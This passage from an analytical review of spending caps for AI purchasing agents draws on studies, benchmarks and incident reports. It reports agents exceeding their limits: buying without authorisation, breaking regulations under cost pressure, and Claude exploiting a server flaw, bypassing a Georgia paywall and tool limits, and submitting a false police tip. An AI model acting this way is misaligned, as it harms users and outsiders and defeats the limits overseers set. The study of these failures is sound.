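The researchers applied this check to the decisions they had already recorded. It removed every unconfirmed purchase based on weak information, across all sixteen models and all five instructions. Under the loosest instruction, it produced 181 requests for confirmation, compared with 657 for asking about every purchase. Only about 2% of the purchases with good information triggered an unnecessary question.

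A check based on the buying agent's own assessment of the information would have caught only 60% of the same purchases. The separate checker came from the same class as GPT-5-mini, one of the most reckless buyers in the study. A model that buys carelessly can apparently still answer a narrow question about evidence well, perhaps because it has no instruction to complete the purchase.

The perfect score partly reflects the experiment's design, because the researchers had deliberately removed the relevant information or made it contradictory, and the checker's task was to notice this. Its verdicts matched the researchers' labels in 96% of cases. Real product pages may be vague, outdated or dishonest. Shimizu and colleagues present the check as a proof of concept, and it covers only one of the factors. It would still approve a final sale, a suspicious seller or an ugly pair of shoes as long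 as the page addressed the user's concern.

### A card with one person's rules

Because people differ on which automatic purchases they would allow, Shimizu and colleagues also tried to predict each person's judgments. They fitted a simple statistical model to each rater's answers, using factors such as price and return policy. These statistical models predicted whether a rater would allow an automatic purchase in a new case with 82% accuracy, compared with 68% for always guessing the rater's more common answer and 72% for the best single combination of model and instruction. A few dozen answers were often enough to fit a rater's model.

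The predictions did not carry over from one kind of purchase to another. For the one rater who judged every case, a model trained on clothing or hotels was right 83% to 91% of the time in the same category but only about 32% of the time in the other, no better than guessing among three options. If the workshop's owner taught an agent when to buy paper without asking, it would still need separate guidance for machinery.

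The researchers then turned each rater's pattern into a short list of written rules, such as confirming first when an item is not returnable, and added this policy card to the agent's prompt. Unauthorised purchases fell for every model, by 35 percentage points on average:

| Model | Without the card | With the card |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 17% |
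| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87% | 48% |

The agents achieved this partly by asking for confirmation more often, in 32% of cases, up from 4%. They also failed to make 36% of the purchases they were allowed to make automatically, up from 15%. The researchers wrote each card from the rater's answers to the same cases they used in the test, so the result shows how well agents follow an accurate card. Cards in real use would be less accurate.

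### Rules that users write themselves

Letting users write the rules would be simpler. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass.

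One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only the ten actions that an AI reviewer passed to them, which included all seven extras. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the extra actions, compared with 60% for those who approved each action and 54% for those with the AI reviewer. After correction for multiple comparisons, the gap between rule-writing and approving each action remained statistically significant, but the gap between rule-writing and the AI reviewer could be due to chance.

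The rules did little because most of them only required the assistant to ask. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 about money, and they usually agreed when asked. Of the 148 extra actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. Among those asked about the lounge pass, 61% of rule-writers approved it, compared with 32% of people who were asked to approve every action. Yan can't explain the difference, and the comparison includes only rule-writers who had chosen to be asked.

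Yan uses "overreach" for any action outside the assigned task, even if the user approves it. Most of those 133 actions would not count under Shimizu and colleagues' definition, because the assistant asked first. Some participants may have thought $12 was a fair price for insurance, and none was spending real money. Still, the result is a reason to be less confident that approval requests stop unwanted purchases. The two purchases totaled $37, so an ordinary travel budget would not have stopped them either.

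Agents that ask too rarely seem to bother users more than agents that ask too often. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified failures that users reported when delegating work to agents. In 276 reports, the agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and in 81 it asked unnecessarily. Another 498 reports involved actions outside the task's intended scope. These counts don't measure how often each failure happens, since people may be more likely to report a deleted file than an annoying question.

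### Bad deals below the limit

The agents in Shimizu and colleagues' study never paid anyone. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave twelve newer models small sums of a dollar-pegged digital currency and had them buy data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Across all models, agents passed 94% of the tasks that tested whether they could buy what they needed within a budget, but only 66% of the tasks with dishonest sellers.

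The difference was largest for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which passed every budget task but only 27% of the tasks with dishonest sellers. When a seller demanded a second payment for something the agent had already bought, agents across the benchmark paid in 52 of 108 cases. Sonnet 5.5 paid in all nine of its cases, while the larger Claude Opus 5.5 refused in all nine of its own.

In one task, both models had a budget of 2.4 cents and faced the same demand for a second payment of a tenth of a cent. Sonnet paid it and finished having spent 1.3 cents. Opus refused, bought the data from another seller for a full cent and finished at 2.2 cents. Sonnet failed the task although it had spent less, and nothing in the two totals would reveal that it was the one to pay twice. (In this instance giving in was cheaper. With larger invoices, an agent that pays whenever a seller asks again could lose much more.)

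Agents can also pay a fair price for information and learn nothing from it. When asked to find an investment that met two conditions, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each spent their entire three-cent budget on three web searches. Sol's answer earned full marks, but Luna's earned none.

Three models, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2, passed 79 of the 80 payment tasks with no payment or budget errors. Agents can therefore buy carefully, and a user can get more careful buying by choosing a better model but not by changing the budget limit. However, the budgets were tiny, each model attempted each task once, and the company that built the benchmark also sells access to the models through its own gateway.

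A generous budget can make a deal worse for the user. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), AI buyers bargained with AI sellers over cars, electronics and houses. No buyer overspent when its budget was the list price or 20% above it. But with the larger budget, several of the weaker models paid more than the list price. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer revealed it, despite instructions to keep it private unless necessary. The seller then raised its asking price towards that figure.

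Buyers with large budgets also won smaller discounts. Part of that difference is automatic, because a buyer whose budget is below the list price can only close a deal at a discount. But Zhu and colleagues also saw buyers accept offers as soon as the price fell within budget instead of bargaining further. The models they tested are old by the standards of late 2026. A simple remedy would be to enforce the ceiling in the payment system without disclosing it to the bargaining agent, which may not need it.

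People may not notice when their agent bargains badly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents trade personal belongings with colleagues' agents. Each agent had a $100 budget and could make deals without anyone's approval. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. In a parallel test, the weaker of two Claude models paid an average of $2.45 more for the same item, when the median price was $12. Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Anthropic says it does not recommend deploying agents without approval in this way.

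### A shop that bought tungsten cubes

Anthropic's Project Vend had an AI agent run a small shop in the company's office. Under the agent's instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, the shop would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. In the first phase, in early 2025, the agent used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money steadily. Employees persuaded it to grant discounts and give away stock. The sharpest loss came after it bought metal cubes and priced them below cost. Anthropic reports that it also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

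A purchase limit would have reduced the loss on the cubes by restricting how many the agent could buy. It would not have prevented the discounts or the missed $85 profit.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the shop's second phase, when it had newer models and better tools and made money in most weeks. The agent still had to check with a person before each purchase. Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was making the agent research prices and delivery times before it answered a customer.

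It also gave the shopkeeper an AI manager, which worked less well. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up the revenue entirely. It approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that the manager ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. Shimizu and colleagues' checker had a much narrower job, since it only had to answer one question and didn't have to please customers.

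Reporters at the Wall Street Journal then ran their own version of the shop. According to an article that To Vima republished, they persuaded the agent to buy a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and it then gave everything away. It ended up more than $1,000 in debt. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313* describes the losses as larger than the initial budget, so this was also a failure to enforce the limit. A hard cap would eventually have stopped the buying, but it could not have kept the agent from setting every price to zero, because giving away stock the shop already owns uses none of the purchasing budget.

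Later versions seem more capable but still struggle with many tasks at once. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, the company that built the shops with Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the agent is very good at a single task but becomes "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at once. A busy purchasing agent also has to handle many tasks at the same time.

If the workshop lowers its agent's monthly budget from $2,000 to $1,000, it halves the most the agent can spend on things the workshop doesn't want. The agent's choices won't improve, and the lower limit will block a good order as readily as a bad one. To improve the choices, the workshop needs a better agent, or a person or second model to review purchases before the agent makes them.

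## Why does harm move to what the budget does not count?

A budget can also change which action an agent takes, and the new action may harm people the principal never hears from. Suppose an agent needs data for a market report. It can buy a licensed dataset for $8, which earns a reward of 10 and harms nobody. Or it can scrape the data, copying it automatically from websites whose owners forbid this. Scraping costs $1 in computing, earns a reward of 9 because the data is messier, and does 9 units of harm to other people.

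The agent buys the licence when it has no cap, but it can't afford the licence under a $5 cap, so it scrapes instead. Spending falls from $8 to $1, and harm rises from 0 to 9. The principal's records show 90% of the reward for an eighth of the spending.

| Spending cap | What the agent does | Reward | Spending | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or at least $8 | Buys the licence | 10 | $8 | 0 |
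| From $1 to $7.99 | Scrapes | 9 | $1 | 9 |
| Below $1 | Nothing | 0 | $0 | 0 |

Tightening the cap therefore raises the harm at one point and removes it at another, where the work stops too.

Softer limits cause the same switch. If training deducts λ points for each dollar the agent spends, buying the licence scores 10 − 8λ and scraping scores 9 − λ, so the agent scrapes when λ is above 1/7. Under an average limit of $5, the best policy buys the licence in four cases out of seven and scrapes in the other three, with an average harm of about 3.9.

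The cap's effect depends on the agent's next-best option. If scraping earned 11, the agent would scrape with or without the cap. If a free public dataset earned 9.5, the agent would use that when it couldn't afford the licence, and the cap would harm nobody.

### When a cap reduces harm and when it adds to it

What a cap does to harm depends on how the harm relates to the capped resource.

| Relation of harm to spending | Example | Effect of a tighter cap |
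|---|---|---|
| Harm rises with spending | A loop that damages live records with every paid call | Both fall |
| Harm replaces spending | Scraping data instead of buying it | Spending falls and harm can rise |
| Harm costs almost nothing | Sending a false report through a web form | Harm barely changes |

The accounting agent that ran up a $50,000 bill was in a loop like the one in the top row, so a cap would have limited both the bill and the damage. Economists would call harm and spending complements in that case and substitutes in the scraping case.

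Some harm costs almost nothing to cause. Suppose filling in a web form uses one cent of tokens. A budget of $2,000 would pay for 200,000 forms, and halving it would still leave enough for 100,000. To prevent even a second form, the principal would have to set the cap below two cents, and the agent could then do no useful work.

One agent can do harm in all of these ways. If the workshop halves its purchasing agent's budget, the agent may order less and so produce less packaging waste. But it may also switch to a cheaper supplier that dumps chemicals in a river, and it can still email the customer list to a stranger. The fall in spending doesn't show whether total harm went up or down.

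### What happens to anything a goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of a more general version of this problem. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The person gives a robot (the paper's word for any AI agent) a goal that includes only some of these attributes, and the robot maximizes that goal as far as it can.

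A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits what the robot can achieve. Here s lists the levels of all the attributes, and C rises whenever any of them rises. Once the robot reaches the constraint, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The constraint comes from scarcity in the world, such as limited land or attention, and is not a budget the person sets. Without it, the robot could keep improving the attributes in its goal forever without lowering the others.

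Their example is a website that recommends content. The owner values the sum of four attributes, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention and page space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100.

Suppose the goal counts only revenue and engagement, which start at 1 each, while diversity and well-being start at 7 each. Suppose also that no attribute can fall below zero. If the robot treats the two attributes in each pair equally, it moves through these states:

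| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Robot's score | Total value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The owner gains until the four attributes are equal and loses from then on, although the robot's score keeps rising.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal ends at its lowest possible level. If any were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise its score. They point out that the lowest level may be tolerable.

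Under their main theorem, the robot's optimisation will eventually take the owner below any given level of value, however low, if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the goal mentions, but it requires that the possible states worth at least any given amount to the owner form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a result that is either impossible or undesirable. The condition typically holds when each further unit of an attribute matters less to the owner or takes more resources to produce than the one before. When it fails, some incomplete goals no longer guarantee a loss.

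The theorem also assumes that the robot pursues its goal to the limit and that all the attributes compete for the same resources. In practice, some attributes don't compete. For example, a purchasing agent may be able to find a lower price without reducing anyone's privacy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can represent a spending cap, although they don't discuss one. The money left in the account is an attribute, and a hard budget sets a minimum for it. If the goal doesn't include money, the agent spends down to that minimum, and every other attribute the goal omits falls to its own minimum. The main theorem still applies as long as one of those other minimums is low enough.

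A floor under one attribute can also push another further down. Suppose the website's robot reaches a score of 12, with revenue and engagement at 6 each. If it has taken equally from diversity and well-being, each stands at about 3.7. With a floor of 5 under well-being, diversity has to drop to about 1.7 for the same score. The floor moves harm to diversity, but it still leaves the owner better off if the robot goes on to its maximum, with a total of 17.2 instead of 14.1 without the floor.

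### Paying for the task that can be measured

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom reached a related result about employees. Suppose a warehouse worker will work eight hours a day for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how the time is split between packing orders and checking equipment. The employer can count packed orders but can't observe how carefully the worker checks the equipment.

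On a fixed wage, the worker divides the day as the employer asks. With a bonus for each packed order, an hour of packing pays more than an hour of checking, so the worker spends all eight hours packing, even if the bonus is small. If the business can't run without checked equipment, the best bonus is zero. Holmström and Milgrom showed that this is true even for a worker who doesn't mind risk, whereas earlier theory had explained weak bonuses mainly by workers' dislike of risky pay.

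The result depends on the two tasks competing for the worker's time. If packing orders made equipment faults easier to spot, a bonus for packing could improve both tasks.

A charge for spending works like the bonus, because it rewards the one thing the principal measures. An agent can save $100 by finding a better price, skipping a safety inspection or using data it hasn't paid for, and the meter records the same saving each time. A hard cap is milder in one way, because it gives the agent no reason to save unless the planned purchase would exceed it, so a cap of $20 would have changed nothing in the dataset example.

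### Agents that do not optimise hard

Both results describe agents that find the best response to their incentives. Many real agents fail to do so, and that can help or hurt. For example, the website's owner would do best with a robot that stopped at a score of 10, well short of its maximum.

But a poor optimiser may also be wasteful. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's worst case, the robot makes almost no progress on its goal while destroying a great deal of something else. If the person can't rule this out, the only safe choice is to switch the robot off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better guarantee by assuming an "efficient" robot, which takes from the attributes left out of its goal only what it needs to raise its score. As long as such a robot makes only small changes, it benefits the person if its goal contains the attributes where a given amount of resources currently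 does them the most good.

A cap can move harm even if the agent chooses at random. Suppose the agent that needs data is equally likely to buy the licence, scrape or ask its principal for help. It scrapes a third of the time, so the average harm is 3. If the cap rules out the purchase and the agent chooses evenly between the other two, the average harm rises to 4.5. This is a smaller increase than for the perfect optimiser, whose harm went from 0 to 9, but in both cases harm rises because the cap removed a harmless option.

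If an agent stops and reports the problem when a payment fails, the task goes unfinished but outsiders aren't harmed. In the workplace tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, most agents didn't take the forbidden shortcut even when it was the only way to finish the task. If the agent in the dataset example scraped in one case out of six after reaching its cap, the average harm would be 1.5, and the principal would have no data in the other five cases. On this evidence, a binding cap on today's agents leaves the principal with unfinished work more often than it pushes harm onto outsiders.

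The agents that Lamb and colleagues trained on tight step budgets learned to make more app calls in each step, because the budget didn't count calls. This harmed nobody, but the same learning process could favour a harmful substitute if it earned more reward.

### Breaking rules to save money

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested a choice similar to the one between licensing and scraping. Twelve language models each acted as a company's purchasing assistant and had to recommend one of five toner suppliers. The prompt mentioned a state environmental regulation on purchases above $1,000. The two suppliers with the relevant certificate charged $5,200 and $5,800. The three without it charged $2,800 to $3,100, delivered sooner and had better reviews. An agent could save the company at least $2,100 by ignoring the regulation.

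The researchers then added different kinds of pressure. The table averages their published results for the twelve models when the prompt mentioned no fine:

| Added to the prompt | Recommended a certified supplier | Models that did so less often |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | – |
| An employee's remark that the budget is really tight | 51% | 8 of 12 |
| A board policy that makes cost the top priority | 5% | 12 of 12 |
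| A request for faster delivery than certified suppliers offer | 11% | 12 of 12 |

Cost pressure raised violations, and a casual remark was enough to do so in most of the models. The board policy is weaker evidence for the effect of cost pressure alone, because it included an instruction to departments not to let fines deter them when the expected fine was less than the extra cost of complying. That comes close to ordering a violation.

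Compliance also depends on how the regulation is worded. In these tests, the agents were told only that a regulation covered such purchases and that the legal department wanted people to know. Some agents may not have read this as an obligation. When the prompt included an explicit statement that the regulation required certified suppliers, and no pressure or fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time.

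None of the tests enforced a spending cap. The request for fast delivery came closest, because it set a time limit that neither certified supplier could meet. A $5,000 cap on the order would have excluded the same two suppliers. An agent under such a cap might refuse to choose, but we can't tell how often from the compliance rates, because Okamoto and colleagues left out answers that named no supplier.

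Adding a fine for violations sometimes made them more common. Google's Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the prompt stated the certification requirement without a fine, but only 34% of the time when the prompt added a $2,400 fine and described an audit as unlikely. The researchers put the expected fine at $480, far less than the $2,400 an agent could save by choosing the cheapest supplier over the cheapest certified one. With a likely fine of $7,200, compliance returned to 100%. A principal who charges an agent for harm has to set the charge high enough, or the agent may cause the harm and treat the charge as an ordinary expense.

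An instruction to obey all laws, whatever the user asks, raised average compliance under the budget remark from 51% to 69%, about the level without the remark. The instruction helped less with the delivery request, where compliance reached only 45%.

In 96% of violations across the study, the agent's answer mentioned the regulation. A person reading the answers could therefore have caught most of the violations, but on a spending report each one would look like a saving.

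### Harm for a few cents

Some harmful actions save the agent little or no money, and a tight budget doesn't cause them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-reading tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

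In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report that quotes Anthropic's account, Claude's instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts, the use of personal data and destructive submissions, but did not forbid filling in and sending forms. In a form on a police website about unsolved murders in Philadelphia, Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the website contained no description of the perpetrator.

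The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). So the harm was small, but not because of the spending rules. The agent was already forbidden to buy anything, which amounts to a purchase budget of zero, and a few sentences use hardly any tokens. If the spam filter had missed the tip, detectives could have spent hours on it, and none of that time would have appeared on Anthropic's bill.

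Another case is closer to the dataset example. Anthropic was using Claude to collect public data for an internal statistics project. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026) reports the company's explanation that an old version of a Georgia state website gave visitors an access token, and that Claude requested one without being asked. Claude then retrieved vote counts that the state normally charges for. Anthropic said Claude changed no voting records and took no individual voters' records.

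In the Georgia case, an agent got for free what others pay for, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that a spending cap caused it. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its October report as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. A declined payment is also a restriction, so a cap could plausibly trigger the same behaviour. We can't tell from the Georgia case how often that would happen, or whether Claude would have paid if it had been given the money.

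Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such actions.

### Who bears a loss within the limit?

When an agent makes a bad purchase below its limit, the person who set the limit usually bears the loss. US payment rules protect consumers mainly against payments they didn't authorise. Under Regulation E, which covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, a customer who reports a stolen card within two business days of discovering the theft can lose at most $50.

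That protection doesn't cover losses caused by someone the customer chose to trust. The official commentary on Regulation E makes customers fully liable if they give another person a card and permission to use it, and that person spends more than they allowed. They remain liable until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission. Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, limits the customer's losses from unauthorised use to $50, but a purchase isn't unauthorised if the buyer had actual, implied or apparent authority.

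Suppose a user gives a shopping agent a card with a $200 limit, and it buys a $90 pair of shoes that the user would have rejected. If a human assistant had bought them, the user would bear the loss. The rules were written with people and organisations in mind, so it's less clear how they classify an AI agent. But if the agent counts as the user's own software, the user made the payment and probably still bears the loss. US law on electronic contracts also allows an automated "electronic agent" to make a binding contract, if its action is legally attributable to the person it binds.

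The user may still be able to return the shoes, or dispute the charge if they never arrived. The user might also have a claim against the company that supplied the agent, depending on its terms. A malicious web page that tricks the agent into paying is a harder case, because the user authorised the agent but not the trick. Zhang and colleagues' review of blockchain payments between agents lists "misuse under valid authorization" among the main unsolved problems.

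A $200 limit caps how much the user can lose on the card, but it doesn't shift any of that loss to the bank. A firm like the workshop has even less protection, because Regulation E applies only to accounts held for personal, family or household purposes.

These rules also cover only the payment. If an agent scrapes someone's data, that person has no charge to dispute. They would have to discover the scraping, identify who was responsible and bring a claim under another law, such as copyright or privacy law. A principal whose cap leads its agent to scrape may therefore keep the savings without ever compensating that person.

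### Limits set by the people on the receiving end

People who receive unwanted work from agents can set limits of their own. Suppose agents submit more research papers to an online archive than its moderators can read. The archive could allow each submitter only two papers a month.

A cap on submissions directly limits the moderators' workload, however little each paper costs to produce. Limiting the sender's spending would hardly reduce that workload, because sending another paper costs almost nothing.

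The rule wouldn't cap the total, since 20,000 people could still send 40,000 papers a month. It would also delay a researcher with three good papers as much as one with three bad ones.

A cap set by the recipient works best against harm that comes from volume. If the Philadelphia police had limited each visitor to one tip a month, Claude's false tip would still have been within the limit.

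## What should be capped: spending, actions, impact or optimisation?

Besides capping an agent's spending, a principal can restrict which actions the agent may take, penalise changes it makes outside the task, or limit how hard it searches for the best option. Economists have studied limits on spending and actions since the 1970s, mostly for managers and public agencies. Limits on impact and search come from AI safety research.

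### A ceiling for an agent that spends too much

Suppose the workshop's agent orders repairs, and the right amount to spend on each one is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. The agent can tell what the right amount is and the owner can't, but the agent always prefers to spend $200 more than that. The owner can't pay the agent to be thrifty and can only choose which amounts to allow. If the owner's loss is the square of the error in dollars, the rules compare like this:

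| Rule | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| No ceiling | 40,000 |
| Ceiling of $900 | 31,000 |
| Ceiling of $800 | 29,333 |
| Ceiling of $600 | 40,000 |
| Exactly $500 every time | 83,333 |

A $600 ceiling is no better than none, because the harm from underfunding expensive repairs cancels the gain from restraining the agent. The best ceiling equals the average right amount in the cases where it binds. Here that is $800, because the agent wants to spend more than $800 whenever the right amount is above $600, and those amounts average $800. An agent that prefers to spend $300 extra needs a lower ceiling, $700. If the agent prefers to spend $500 or more extra, the owner does best to ignore its information and spend $500 every time.

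The economist Bengt Holmström posed this problem in work that includes *On The Theory of Delegation* (1980). The principal picks a set of permitted actions, and the better-informed agent chooses one of them. A larger set lets the agent use more of its information but leaves more room for its bias. The best set is often an interval, with only a ceiling if the agent always wants too much, and a floor as well if it sometimes wants too little. Alonso and Matouschek show in *Optimal Delegation* that a single interval is best when the agent's preferences are similar enough to the principal's.

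To set the ceiling, the owner has to know how biased the agent is, and few owners could put a dollar figure on an AI agent's bias.

### One budget for many decisions

A budget that covers many decisions can work without that figure. In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel (2014) looks for rules that protect a principal against the worst agent it might have. He calls a rule aligned delegation if it leads all possible agents to act as though they shared the principal's preferences.

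Let θ be the right amount for a repair, a the amount the agent spends and b its bias. The owner wants to minimise (a − θ)² and the agent wants to minimise

(a − θ − b)² = (a − θ)² − 2ba + terms the agent can't affect

Over many repairs, the two therefore disagree only about total spending, the sum of the a's. If the owner fixes that total in advance, they agree on how to divide it among the repairs. Suppose two repairs should cost $300 and $700. Without a limit, an agent with a bias of $200 per repair spends $500 and $900. If it must spend a total of exactly $1,000, it spends $300 and $700, and it would do the same with a bias of $2,000.

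In a 2011 working paper, Frankel calculates how much of the possible gain such a budget captures when the right amounts are evenly distributed, as in the repair example. The table's scale runs from 0%, for spending $500 on every repair, to 100%, for spending the right amount on each. The alternative to a budget is a fixed list of amounts, such as $333 and $667, which the agent assigns to the repairs.

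| Repairs | Budget, all needs known at the start | Fixed list, all needs known at the start | Budget, one repair at a time | Fixed list, one repair at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 25% | 19% |
| 3 | 67% | 50% | 39% | 31% |

On the same scale, the $800 ceiling on each repair captures 65%. An owner who knows the bias is $200 should therefore prefer the ceiling for two or three repairs that arrive one at a time. The budget is better when the bias is unknown and could be very large, or when there are many repairs. With ten repairs known at the start, the budget captures 90%.

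Frankel's budget is an exact total, so the agent has to spend all of it. *Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel, 2016) shows that a ceiling on the weighted average of the agent's actions can be exactly optimal when the agent's biases are constant. More general caps come close to the best possible result when there are many independent decisions. A ceiling also avoids some waste. If two repairs should cost $200 each, the agent with the $200 bias spends $800 under a $1,000 ceiling but would have to spend $1,000 under an exact total.

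### Do AI agents fit the assumptions?

These results assume the agent is biased by the same amount on every decision. Frankel points out that a budget works badly if the agent leans towards extreme choices or moderate ones, like a teacher who gives every student a B. He shows that fixing the variance of the choices as well as their total can solve this, but few principals could say in advance how much their purchases should vary.

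The shopping agents that Shimizu and colleagues tested became more willing to buy on weak information when stock was low, so their bias wasn't constant.

The theory also assumes that the agent divides its budget as well as possible. The models that Wang and colleagues tested didn't. They used more than an equal share of a tight budget on whichever problem came first. Fixing the total can remove a conflict of interest, but it doesn't make an agent better at planning.

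Another assumption is that everything the principal cares about depends on the amounts spent and the needs they meet. If one repair firm dumps its waste in a river and another doesn't, an agent could spend the right amount on the wrong firm. A further assumption is that all spending counts towards the total, which was false in the Codex case because the agent's programs used separately billed services.

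The best match is probably a large number of similar purchases, such as model calls for a batch of documents. The agent makes many decisions, can see which documents are difficult, and has less left for the rest if it overspends on one.

### Agents that bargain with suppliers

A purchasing agent usually has to find out what a supplier will accept. *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) analyses an organisation that buys through a division which values the goods more than the organisation does. Only the supplier knows its own costs. The division offers it a menu of quantities and prices, and the supplier picks an option from it. The organisation can't talk to the supplier, but it can restrict which menus the division offers.

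The organisation's best policy is to cap expected spending and leave the division free below the cap. The two disagree only about how much to buy. Both want to buy any given average quantity as cheaply as possible, so the organisation gains nothing by interfering with how the division bargains. The proof requires that the gap between their valuations never narrows as the goods become more valuable to the division, and that the distribution of those values meets a technical condition.

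A limit on each purchase can distort good bargaining. In a simplified example without secret costs, suppose paper costs $4 a box in half the months and $8 in the rest. An agent buys 100 boxes in a cheap month and 25 in an expensive one, so it spends $300 a month on average, at $4.80 a box. If the owner caps every month at $300, the agent can buy only 75 boxes in a cheap month, and its average price rises to $5.

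This argument supports a cap on expected (average) spending, which wouldn't stop a thief with a stolen card from running up an enormous bill in one month. To enforce this cap, the organisation must also know how likely the supplier is to choose each item on the menu.

Thereze and Vaidya find an alternative that is easier to enforce, a schedule that sets a maximum total price for each quantity. A payment system could check each order against it. The schedule works as well as the cap on expected spending if the supplier's costs follow a standard pattern and higher costs are more likely than lower ones. Otherwise, a division that badly wants more can sometimes buy more by leaving certain quantities off the menu.

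All of this assumes that the division dislikes spending, though less than it should. An agent that treats every price below its ceiling as equally acceptable has no reason to bargain, so leaving it free to bargain achieves little.

### Budgets that expire

Most budgets also have an end date, after which unspent money is lost. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that US federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on purchases in the last week of the financial year as in an average week before it.

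Their explanation applies even to careful agencies. An agency can't predict what it will need later, so it holds money back early in the year. If no emergency comes, the leftover money will soon expire, so the agency loses nothing by spending it, even on projects worth less than they cost. Congress may also take unspent money as a sign that the agency needs less next year.

An early version of the study covered 14.6 million purchases between 2004 and 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. Agencies spent 8.7% of the money in the last week of the year, compared with 1.9% if they had spread it evenly. Liebman and Mahoney also checked quality ratings for 686 large computing projects. The odds of a lower rating were 2.2 to 5.6 times as high for projects that began in the last week. According to the American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017), which summarises the published article, 26% of last-week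 projects received one of the two lowest scores, compared with 3% of other projects.

The Department of Justice, which may carry unspent computing money into the next year, had a much smaller year-end surge in computing purchases and no drop in quality, though the quality comparison covers one agency and few contracts. In a simulation, letting every agency carry money over produced as much value from 87 cents as a dollar produced without carry-over. A three-month grace period achieved almost three quarters of that gain. The benefit depends on Congress not cutting the next budget by the amount carried over.

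Frankel's exact budget has a similar flaw when decisions come one at a time. With $1,000 for two repairs, the agent spends $250 on the first, plus half of what that repair should cost, and spends the rest on the second. If the first should cost $900, the agent spends $700 on it, and the second gets $300 even if it should cost $50.

Whether an AI agent rushes to spend depends on its training. If it is rewarded for completing purchases but not for returning money, it has the same incentive as the agencies. The workshop could let its agent carry money over, but this raises the most it can lose at once. If the agent spent only $500 of its $2,000 budget each month, then after five months the card would have $9,500 available to the agent, or to anyone who stole the card. Capping the balance at $3,000 would keep some of the flexibility and much of the protection.

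### Penalising side effects

A limit on actions, whether a run-time filter, a check before purchase or a price ceiling, works only against harm that the principal can name in advance. Researchers who study side effects look for a measure that also covers what the principal forgot to mention, such as the attributes that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot drives to their lowest levels.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose attainable utility preservation (AUP), which measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase. The designer supplies several auxiliary goals, which don't have to include the right one. For each goal i, Qᵢ is the most future reward the agent could earn if it switched to that goal. The agent then maximises

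reward − λ × (sum of |Qᵢ after the action − Qᵢ after doing nothing|) / (sum of Qᵢ after doing nothing)

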